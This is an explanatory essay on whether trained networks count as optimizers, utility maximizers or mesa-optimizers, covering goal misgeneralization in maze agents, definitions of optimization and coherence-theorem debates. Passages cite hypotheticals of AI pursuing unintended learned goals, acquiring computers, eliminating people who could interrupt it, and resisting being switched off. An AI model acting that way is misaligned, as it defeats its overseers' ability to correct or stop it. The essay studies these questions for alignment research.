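# Optimizer, Utility Maximizer and Mesa-Optimizer as Descriptions of Trained Neural Networks

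## Three descriptions of a trained network

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence apply the terms optimizer, utility maximizer and mesa-optimizer to neural networks. Roughly, an optimizer searches through possibilities for one that scores well by some criterion. A utility maximizer, a notion from economics and decision theory, makes choices that all fit a single scale of better and worse outcomes. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by another optimizer's search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term for neural networks that become optimizers during training.

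"Optimizer", "utility maximizer" and "mesa-optimizer" describe a trained network in different ways, though all three can sound like ways of saying that it has a goal. Evidence for one description may have no bearing on another. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how engineers train a network and what training produces.

### How engineers train a network

A neural network is a mathematical function. Its inputs are numbers, such as the colour values of each pixel in a picture. These pass through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and come out as other numbers, which might stand for "cat" and "dog" or for "left" and "right". The multipliers are called the network's weights, and changing them changes the output for the same picture. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies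 a network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes and has 3.5 million weights and similar adjustable numbers. Language models typically have billions, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) calls them unfathomable to the engineer.

Gradient descent sets a network's weights automatically, starting from random values. Engineers choose a loss, a formula that turns the network's output on a training example into a number that is large when the output is bad. For each weight w, the procedure calculates ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss L would change if w increased slightly, and replaces w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size. This moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this on batch after batch of examples, often many thousands of times.

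Engineers often have no list of right answers for a system that acts, such as a maze-running agent. In reinforcement learning, they instead write code that gives the agent a numerical reward after each move, based on what happens. The agent tries moves, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make moves that led to more reward more probable. These adjustments are meant to increase the expected return, which is the average over many runs of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the r's are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Because γ makes later rewards count for less, the agent gets a higher return by reaching the same reward sooner.

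Loss and reward measure how good a network's outputs are, but don't specify how the network should produce them. Hubinger and colleagues emphasize that current methods select networks by performance and influence their internal workings only coarsely, for example by penalizing large weights.

The trained network is the same function with its weights frozen. In an agent, that function is a policy, the rule the agent uses to pick an action based on what it has observed. The maze agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) have no memory, so their policy simply maps a picture of the maze to a probability for each move. The reward is part of the training code. After training, the agent's actions depend on its weights and its input, and the reward matters only through how it has already changed the weights.

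### What training leaves open

The training distribution is the range of situations a training run covers, along with how often each occurs. Engineers normally test a network on new examples from the same distribution, and a good score is a reason to expect good scores on more examples like them. The score doesn't guarantee good performance in situations unlike those in training, which are called out of distribution. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as a matter of definition, because the training objective measures error on data from the training domain and so leaves performance elsewhere unspecified.

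The gap matters more because networks that do equally well in training can behave differently outside it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained networks while varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights, among other things. The resulting networks performed similarly on ordinary test data but differently on stress tests built to probe other conditions. This pattern held in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and training produces one of them more or less by chance.

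### The red-door maze

Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example of the same gap for an agent. Engineers train it in mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors are red, and nothing else in the mazes is, so a rule that gave 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise would have produced the same rewards. The engineers then move the agent to mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. It may walk reliably to the blue door, or just as reliably to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it may also do neither and fail altogether.

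More training in red-door mazes will not settle whether the agent seeks doors or redness. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a maze as non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal (redness) is also optimal for the true goal (doors). Such a maze provides no training signal against pursuing redness, because an agent that does so optimally already collects the maximum reward.

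A few blue doors in training may not be enough either. If returns range from 0 to 1 and one maze in 200 has a blue door, an agent that always seeks red loses at most one point in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most 0.005 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.005 of the optimum could therefore produce that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this outcome is possible but do not address how probable it is. In practice, a few such examples can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level, and the agents learned to run right and ignore the coin when it lay elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

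The same team also ran a test similar to the red-door test. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. Leaving out the cases in which the red line blocked the way, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time in a sample of 102, so it seemed to follow colour more than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in a simpler maze that let them train over a thousand agents. They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents went to the gem. When the line was green, many went to the line and others still went to the gem, typically without any loss of skill. This happened because computers store yellow as a mix of red and green, and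 the agents had learned to detect the line mainly through one of those two colour channels. Which channel an agent used depended on chance. An agent that used the green channel therefore seemed to prefer lines in one test and the colour green in another.

The same caution applies to the red-door maze. A network may respond to some feature that matches neither "doors" nor "red things", the two goals that come naturally to a human observer. Some of the agents also lost skill when the test line was blue, so plain failure should be included as the third possible outcome.

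### Claims about inner workings and claims about behaviour

Applied to the red-door agent, the three descriptions come to this:

- To call it an optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues use the word, is to say that its network looks through possible moves or routes, scores them by a criterion stored inside it, and picks by the score.
- To call it a utility maximizer is to say that its choices match those of an agent that always takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average of some utility function, a function that assigns a number to each outcome.
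- To call it a mesa-optimizer is to say that it is an optimizer in the sense just given, and that gradient descent, rather than a programmer, put the search and the criterion there.

The optimizer and mesa-optimizer claims are about a network's inner workings. Two agents could make the same move in every maze even though one is an optimizer and the other follows a long list of rules of thumb. Some authors instead define optimizers by their effects on the world, and under that definition the optimizer claim is not about inner workings. The utility-maximizer claim, in the form given here, is only about behaviour, so if two agents always make the same choices, it is true of both or of neither.

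People often describe behaviour in terms of goals without making any claim about mechanism. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) gives the old example of a thermostat, which "tries" to keep a room at a certain temperature whether or not any part of it represents that intention. Some philosophers, including Jerry Fodor, have held that having a goal requires an inner representation of it. Sen Sharma and colleagues looked for such a representation in a language model that writes code. They found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text to the current position, whose output encoded the next step of the task. When they copied that output into a run in a different programming language, the model wrote the same operation in that language in up to 96% of cases. This is evidence that the model holds a usable representation of what it is about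 to do. It falls well short of showing internal search, in which the model would compare alternatives before choosing one.

Researchers can also ask both kinds of question about one agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to move to a goal square in a grid maze and compared its moves with the best possible ones. It did well in small open grids and worse in large or cluttered ones. In some mazes they added a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. After these behavioural tests, they trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict a given fact from a network's intermediate numbers, and recovered a rough map showing the positions of the agent and the goal.

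The researchers looked inside the network partly because an agent's behaviour depends on both its goals and its skill. An agent that keeps missing the goal square may be aiming for something else, or it may just be bad at solving mazes.

### What to expect when the doors are blue

Suppose testers put the red-door agent in a maze with a blue door, and it walks past the door and goes to a red key. The description they accept determines what they should expect the agent to do next and what they should look for in its weights.

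If the agent is an optimizer, it should reach the key even in a layout unlike any from training, such as one with the usual sort of corridor walled off, because a search works out the route afresh each time. Inspecting the network should reveal the parts of that search: one that produces candidate routes, one that scores them, and a criterion on which the scores depend. Changing that criterion from "red" to "door" should make the same machinery take the agent to doors.

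Describing a trained network as a utility maximizer means expecting its choices to be consistent. If, other things being equal, the agent chooses a red key over a blue door and a green ball over a red key, it should not choose a blue door over a green ball. The description doesn't specify which object the agent ranks highest or what the network's weights are. Even a giant table listing one action for every possible picture would qualify if those actions were consistent, so finding no search process or stored criterion would not be a reason to reject the description.

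The mesa-optimizer description adds that training produced the network's internal optimizer, which changes how one would expect the network to behave. If programmers had written a route planner with the goal "reach a door", one would expect the agent to head for the blue door as long as it could recognise it as a door. If gradient descent produced the planner, its criterion could be doors, redness or anything else that earned reward in red-door mazes. Hubinger and colleagues expect such an agent to keep pursuing its own criterion when the mazes change, because the network computes its actions from that criterion and not from the reward.

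In the red-door mazes, a perfect door-seeker and a perfect red-seeker can behave exactly alike, so watching them there may never tell them apart. An inspector who could read the stored criterion might tell them apart without testing them on a blue door. But this only works if the network has a stored criterion, and a network that runs on rules of thumb ("turn towards red, otherwise follow the wall") may not have one.

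Inspections of real networks give less clear results. Mini and colleagues studied a mouse network that had trained with the cheese always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict which, even after they allowed for the number of steps, although straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that only weighed cheese against walking. About halfway through the network, they found eleven channels (grids of intermediate numbers) that tracked where the cheese was. Setting a single number in one of them to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching spot in the maze, though this did not work for every spot, and moving the real cheese worked better. So an inspector can find a marker for a target in a trained network and partly redirect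 the agent by editing it. Such a marker could be used by either a search with the cheese as its criterion or a simple rule that moves the mouse towards whatever spot is marked.

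## What makes something an optimizer

Whether the maze-running mouse counts as an optimizer depends on the definition. Writers on AI risk have proposed several, which differ even on whether a thermostat is one.

### Hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a measure of optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It captures how unlikely an equally good result would be by chance. To calculate it, one needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way of weighting the outcomes. If there are finitely many, simply counting them will do:

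optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached)

The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means the target is half the size. Suppose a maze has 1,024 squares, ranked by how close they are to the door. An agent that finishes on the door square has reached the top outcome out of 1,024, which is 10 bits because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If it stops on a square that only three others equal or beat, it has reached one of the top 4 outcomes out of 1,024. That is 1 in 256, or 8 bits.

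The score depends heavily on the ordering. Suppose the agent walks past a blue door and stops on a red key, and half the squares in the maze are at least as close to the door as the key is. The agent scores 1 bit if the squares are ranked by closeness to the door, but 10 bits if they are ranked by closeness to the key.

Any outcome scores highly on a preference ordering made up to fit it. Yudkowsky illustrates this problem with a coin flipped 30 times, asking how we know that a mind didn't want exactly the string that came up. He answers that an assumed preference has to help with prediction. Stating what the system wants and how capable it is should shorten the description of what happens next by more than the statement itself adds. He also requires that no description without optimization be better. For example, we can predict a coin that always lands heads without assuming that it wants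 to.

The meaning of "by chance" is also unclear, as *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects. Picking a maze square at random finds the door one time in 1,024. But an agent that wanders randomly until it bumps into an object might finish at the door a quarter of the time, and reaching the door counts as only 2 bits against that baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the baseline explicit by adding a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action.

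Yudkowsky considers a highly optimized outcome strong evidence that an optimizer produced it. A commenter on his post gives a counterexample. A result worth 10 bits or more has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without an optimizer. But if we know that any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimizer was at work. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the result is with an optimizer compared to without one.

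A trained network's high score helps predict its results. An agent that keeps finishing on door squares in new mazes, for example, will probably do the same in similar ones. The score doesn't show what did the optimizing, or when. Hubinger and colleagues use the same unit, bits, to distinguish two possibilities. Training can supply the bits by selecting a network with finely tuned rules, or the network can supply them by selecting its own actions as it runs. Yudkowsky similarly remarks that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their work once, but the program has to work out each game separately.

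### Searching for a good option

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or moves, guided by an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through settings of the weights, with the loss as its objective. A route planner that compares possible routes by length also qualifies. Producing good results is not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm, and the searching was done by the person who designed it.

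A neural network can meet the definition too. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search into its network. It estimates how good a move is by looking ahead through branching sequences of moves, using an internal representation of the situation. Hubinger and colleagues think a network could learn a similar search without anyone building it in.

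Evan Hubinger defended the focus on mechanism in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. He wanted to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Networks that behave identically in training have the same loss, so which one emerges depends on the inductive biases of the training process, its tendency to produce some kinds of network, such as simple ones, more readily than others. Hubinger argued that one needs to know what an optimizer looks like inside to work out whether those biases favour optimizers.

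Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that gradient descent selects mostly for behaviour and that researchers could say very little about the insides of networks. He suggested that it might therefore be easier to predict that training will produce things that *behave* like optimizers. Hubinger agreed with him about how training works, but replied that a network that searches and one that follows rules of thumb can score equally well in training, and that the difference between them matters in new situations.

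Search can be hard to recognise. An image classifier typically computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score, which sounds a little like comparing candidates, but Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers do not, in general, perform optimization. They also acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

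Finding a clear case of search in a network would show that the network has a criterion for choosing between options, but not that its behaviour as a whole serves one consistent objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives enough structure to expect such an objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### Returning to a target after a disturbance

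In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) looks at whole physical systems instead of trying to pick out the part that optimizes. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way.

One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It starts with an estimate x of 1 and reduces (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the square root of 2. At each step it replaces x with x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2), so the first step takes the estimate from 1 to 1.004. In most programs, overwriting a variable mid-run would either have no effect or cause a crash or a wrong answer. But if someone changes x from 1.2 to 5 while this program is running, it still arrives at 1.414.

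The basin is smaller than Flint describes, since he includes every number the computer can represent. If someone changes x to −1, the program settles on −1.414 instead. If they change it to 30, each step overshoots by more than the last and the program never settles. The example still works and illustrates Flint's more general point that every basin has an edge.

Being an optimizing system is a matter of degree. A ball in a valley qualifies, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a barrier on the slope will stop it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Billiard balls on a table don't qualify, because moving one while they are rolling changes where they all stop. Flint says a network that identifies faces in photographs doesn't qualify either.

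To apply this to the red-door agent, we would consider the agent and the maze together. Without reading any weights, testers could start the agent from many different squares, move it back halfway through a run or block a corridor, and see whether it still reaches the door. If it did, they could expect it to cope with similar disturbances, but they still wouldn't know how it does so.

Flint also asks whether a system is retargetable, meaning that a microscopic change could give it a new target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells in a robot could make it carry a vase to a different place, but no such change would make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. Mini and colleagues' edits to the mouse network are a partial example of retargeting, since changing one number often sent the mouse somewhere else.

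Flint doubts that "is X an optimizer?" always has an answer. He discusses Filan's question of whether a person's liver is optimizing their bank balance, given that they couldn't earn money without it. Flint thinks the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, but he compares asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. On this view, it may be a mistake to ask whether a network is an optimizer without considering the environment it acts in.

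A critical review posted under Flint's essay points out that mathematicians already call this kind of target set an attractor. The reviewer mainly objects that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas the definition also covers bacteria spreading an infection and runaway global warming. The wiki entry *Defining optimization* lists simple attractors as a difficult case for most definitions, because people are usually interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive in some way.

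### Selection and control

Demski (2019), responding to Hubinger and colleagues in *Selection vs Control*, argues that people use "optimizer" for two different kinds of process. In selection, a system tries out options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and eventually outputs one, so bad attempts along the way don't matter. In control, a system gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to use what its sensors detect to adjust its single course, and each adjustment affects what it can do next.

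The distinction between selection and control helps explain why the baseline in the bits calculation is such a problem. A selection process has a given list of options and a given objective, so one can compare its output with a random pick from the list. A control process takes only one course, so whoever does the calculation has to decide what else could have happened, and may also have to guess the objective.

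Many systems involve both search and control. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well in one attempt, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible moves. Demski notes that such a search is only as good as the model it uses, while the program's success as a controller depends on the real game. For example, a maze agent that searched an inaccurate map could find the best route on the map but be blocked by a wall in the real maze.

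Training is often a selection process that produces a controller. One of Demski's examples is a network that engineers train in a physics simulation to control a robot. In the real world, the network gets one attempt at each task. It may or may not do any selection of its own, and we can't tell which from the fact that engineers found it by search.

Demski thinks limiting "optimizer" to selection could leave out systems that matter. A plant achieves complex things in a complex environment with no apparent representation of a target. A network that worked similarly might push powerfully towards something its designers didn't want. Demski suggests the harm could be severe, though not from an explicit plan to turn on its designers.

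He is less sure where the boundary between selection and control lies. His best attempt at drawing it is to say that only the end result counts in selection, while every step counts in control. But natural selection is a counterexample, because it is clearly selection but happens live, with real organisms. He also considers whether "selection" and "control" describe two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system.

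### Seven cases compared

The table applies each definition to the same seven cases. Some verdicts are the authors' own, such as Flint's on the bottle cap and Demski's on the thermostat. Others, including all those for the red-door agent, are inferred from the definitions.

| Case | Optimization power in bits | Internal search? | Optimizing system? | Selection or control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | High, but a simpler description will do | No | No | Neither, or very weak control |
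| Thermostat | Some, but a simpler description will do | No | Yes, together with the room | Control |
| Gradient descent | High | Yes | Yes, together with the computer | Selection |
| Chess engine | High | Yes | Yes, together with the game | Control, using selection |
| Lookup table of good moves | Same as an engine that plays the same moves | No | Yes, as far as its entries reach | Control |
| Red-door agent | High if it reaches its target | Unknown without inspection | Yes, together with the maze, if it copes with disturbances | Control, perhaps using selection |
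| Human | High | Yes | Yes, together with their surroundings | Control, using selection |

Filan objected to definitions based on outcomes with the example of a bottle cap. Suppose each of n water molecules could be inside or outside the bottle. Only one of the 2ⁿ arrangements has them all inside, so a cap that keeps them there scores n bits, an enormous number. Yudkowsky can avoid calling the cap an optimizer because "a rigid lid" is a simpler description. Flint excludes it because a molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back in.

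The definitions disagree more clearly about the thermostat. It may store a target temperature, and it brings the room back to that temperature after someone opens a window. Flint's definition includes it, but Hubinger and colleagues would not count it as an optimizer because it follows a fixed rule rather than searching through alternatives.

A system's behaviour may not reveal whether it is searching. In tic-tac-toe, each of the nine squares is blank or contains an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 board patterns. A programmer could run a search on every legal position, store the best move for each in a lookup table, and then delete the search program. The table would play exactly as the search program did and get the same score in bits. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a model that learns the correct output for each input independently will never be a mesa-optimizer. If the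 rules changed so that three in a row lost the game, the programmer could adapt the search program by changing only how it scores positions, but would have to rebuild the table.

The human case is less contentious. Hubinger and colleagues contrast people with plants, which follow fixed rules that evolution selected because they had worked in the past. Humans inherited such rules too, but their brains also run their own searches, which lets people do things with no precedent in their evolutionary history, such as building computers.

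### Searching without steering

Reliably reaching a target therefore doesn't show that a system searches. Varied tests can rule out some other explanations. If the red-door agent does well in mazes it has never seen, it can't be using a lookup table with one entry per picture, but it could still be following rules of thumb.

Joar Skalse, who wrote the mesa-optimization paper with Hubinger and others, argues in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) that the opposite inference fails as well, because a system that solves an optimization problem is different from one that pushes its environment in a particular direction. A linear program solver finds the numbers that give the best total within certain limits, such as the most profitable load for a lorry. If someone connected its output to the controls of a maze agent, we would have no reason to expect the agent to go anywhere in particular unless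 they had expressed the maze as a problem for the solver.

Skalse's example of steering without search is a simple reinforcement learning agent that stores what it has learned in a table. The example is clear-cut if the table stores one action for each situation, because the agent then does no search. But many such agents store an estimated value for every available action and take the one with the highest value, which is at least a small comparison of scored options.

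Skalse thinks that some arguments about AI risk move from one kind of optimizer to the other without justification. He quotes a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about software that searches for the solution to a problem and also plans how to search. Bostrom suggests that its plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Skalse objects that the passage doesn't explain why a better solver would start choosing outputs for their effects on the world.

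Replying to Skalse's post, Hubinger agreed that a solver won't generally turn itself into a system that steers the world, but pointed out that gradient descent can change a network from the outside. A network might therefore be only a solver early in training and start to steer its environment later. Another commenter imagined an optimizer that searches for the program that will produce an answer fastest, and might select one that hacks a bank account and orders better hardware. Skalse answered that whether this could happen depends on the optimizer's design, because the search algorithm may not have access to the rest of the system's information about the world.

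A third commenter argued that the distinction breaks down because every solver runs on a physical computer and so affects its surroundings. Skalse compares a computer that solves linear programs very quickly with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from switching it off. Both affect the world, and the harmless one might be the better solver. The distinction seems right, since merely giving off heat is very different from choosing actions for their consequences.

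The stronger replies all add something to the search, such as further training or a way for it to account for effects outside the computer. So if we found a search inside a trained network, we still wouldn't know what it searches over or what happens to its output. Hubinger accordingly calls a system an "agent" only if it searches over what its own action should be.

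## Must an agent that avoids sure losses maximize expected utility?

When we call the red-door agent a utility maximizer, we claim that its choices fit together in a certain way, whether or not it searches. People who expect advanced AI to be a utility maximizer often argue that a system whose choices don't fit together this way will throw away things it wants, and that a capable system won't do that. The argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

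### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, for example a 70% chance of a red key and a 30% chance of a dead end. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it finds X at least as good as Y but not the reverse, and it is indifferent if it finds each at least as good as the other. The theorem has four axioms:

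- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if it strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z), for any Z and any p above 0 and below 1.
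- **Continuity:** if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). Here EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …, where p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities of outcomes o₁, o₂, … under X.

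An observer can work out u from the agent's choices. Suppose the red-door agent likes red keys best, dead ends least and blue doors in between. The observer gives the key a utility of 1 and the dead end a utility of 0, then offers the agent a choice between a blue door for certain and a gamble between the key and the dead end. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of yielding the key, the blue door's utility is 0.7. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding a million to each leaves the agent's choices the same.

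The agent doesn't need to store or calculate any of these numbers. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates this with a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no option falls in between. His choices then fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as one of $590,000, even if he has never thought of a price.

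The theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to satisfy the axioms. For that, people turn to money pumps.

### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function fits these preferences, because onion would need a higher utility than itself. The agent starts with a mushroom pizza and will pay a penny to swap any pizza for one it prefers. A trader offers it pineapple, then onion, then mushroom, charging a penny for each swap. The agent ends up with the same kind of pizza it started with and is three pennies poorer.

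This is a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, because another available strategy, refusing every trade, would have left it better off in something it cares about and no worse off in anything else.

Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who defends money-pump arguments, finds this version unconvincing. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he points out that an agent that knows which trades are coming can reason backwards from the last one. It sees that if it accepts onion, it will then buy mushroom. The second trade therefore amounts to giving up pineapple for mushroom, so the agent refuses it. It ends up with pineapple, having paid one penny for a pizza it prefers to the one it had.

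His improved version works on an agent with foresight. This time the agent starts with onion, and the trader announces up to three offers:

1. Pay a penny to keep the onion pizza and hear no more offers.
2. If it refuses, swap onion for pineapple.
3. If it refuses again, swap onion for mushroom.

The agent would accept the third offer, since it prefers mushroom to onion. So at the second offer, it would choose between pineapple and mushroom, and would take pineapple. At the first, it chooses between onion minus a penny and pineapple. It prefers onion by more than a penny, so it pays a penny to keep the onion pizza it already had.

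### From money pumps to a prediction about AI

Steve Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2007. He argued that a system either has preferences that a utility function can represent or has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for nothing. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, repeats his example of a traveller who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. This traveller will waste a lot of money on taxis between the three cities.

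Yudkowsky extends the idea from cycles to rates of exchange. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them at 2 and 3, and no single relative value of apples and oranges is consistent with all three trades. Yudkowsky argues that similar results apply to probabilities, and that together these results point to expected utility.

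The prediction about AI needs two premises. The first is that coherence theorems show that any agent we can't represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI won't follow them. Yudkowsky allows that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that a powerful machine would still look coherent to us if its mistakes were too subtle to notice.

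### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the first premise in his 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*. He examined the theorems that writers on AI risk had cited and found that none establishes the premise.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and similar theorems by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey derive a utility function from axioms that don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens, but they don't constrain preferences. Cox's theorem is also only about beliefs.

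The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent that avoids sure losses must maximize expected utility. It states that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all possible situations. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the weak point in the case, and Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the form of independence given above all assume it. Without completeness, the arguments support only a weaker form of independence.

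Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to do something when faced with two options. If it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, it may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Slightly improving one option distinguishes the two cases. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first as soon as it holds $11, but when there is a preferential gap, a small improvement doesn't create a preference.

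In later discussion he modeled a gap numerically, using careers as the example. Suppose a graduate scores job offers on how much she would love the work and how much it pays. She has only a range of exchange rates between the two, so she prefers one job to another when it scores higher at both ends of the range.

| Job | Love | Money | Score with weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
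|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A+: accountant, better paid | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B: musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

She prefers A+ to A because it scores higher in both columns. But she has no preference between B and either accountant job, even though A+ pays more than A.

### A rule that avoids the losses

A recruiter could try to exploit this gap. Suppose the graduate holds A+ and the recruiter offers to swap it for B. She has no preference between the two, so she might accept. If the recruiter then offers to swap B for A, she might accept that too and end up with A when she could have kept A+.

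Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. An agent that has traded A+ for B will then refuse to trade B for A, because it strictly prefers A+ to A. It keeps B and has lost nothing by its own standards, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B.

He also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what trades are coming and can reason backwards. Suppose an agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because the agent prefers X to Y. Taking Z instead would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer X to both, and with foresight it would never have turned X down.

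In another pump, which Thornley calls single-sweetening, the trades run in the opposite direction. The graduate starts with A and can swap it for B, then B for A+. If she trades only for jobs she strictly prefers, she refuses B and keeps A, although two trades would have got her A+. The rule about past refusals doesn't cover this case, because the better option is still to come. Thornley therefore gave a broader version, the Caprice Rule, under which the agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something it prefers, and chooses freely among the rest. This rules out staying with A, because she could reach A+. So she takes B, and then either keeps it or swaps it for A+.

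No utility function fits these preferences. If we treat her lack of preference as indifference, A+ must have the same utility as B, and B must have the same utility as A. A+ and A would then have equal utility, yet she reliably chooses A+ over A.

### Is it only a matter of definition?

One commenter objected that Thornley's title depends on an odd definition of "coherence theorem." Every theorem has assumptions, the commenter argued, so the term could reasonably cover one that assumes completeness and concludes that an undominated agent maximizes expected utility. The commenter also proved a small theorem from the absence of money pumps: if an agent will pay to move from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to return to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles. The commenter acknowledged that the proof assumes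 completeness, because it assumes the agent has a price for every swap. They ended up agreeing about what the theorems prove but not about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

The objection to the title seems fair, but it doesn't rescue the prediction about AI, which needs some reason to expect completeness.

Yudkowsky tried to supply one in a comment. If an agent can't compare two goods, he argued, it shouldn't object to swapping them, so he could swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump. Thornley's rule gives the agent a reason to object. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete case of something that powerfully steers the future, doesn't look like an expected-utility maximizer and isn't dominated, since a rock isn't dominated either, because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock can be represented as indifferent between everything, which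 makes its preferences complete. The graduate's choices are a better example of what Yudkowsky wanted, although they don't show that a powerful AI would have gaps in its preferences like hers.

*Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim precisely and gives a counterexample that doesn't depend on incomplete preferences. A player can refuse to play and get 0, or name a whole number. The player gets −1 if that number matches a hidden one and +1 if it doesn't. These figures only rank the outcomes, so −1 could stand for death and +1 for a biscuit.

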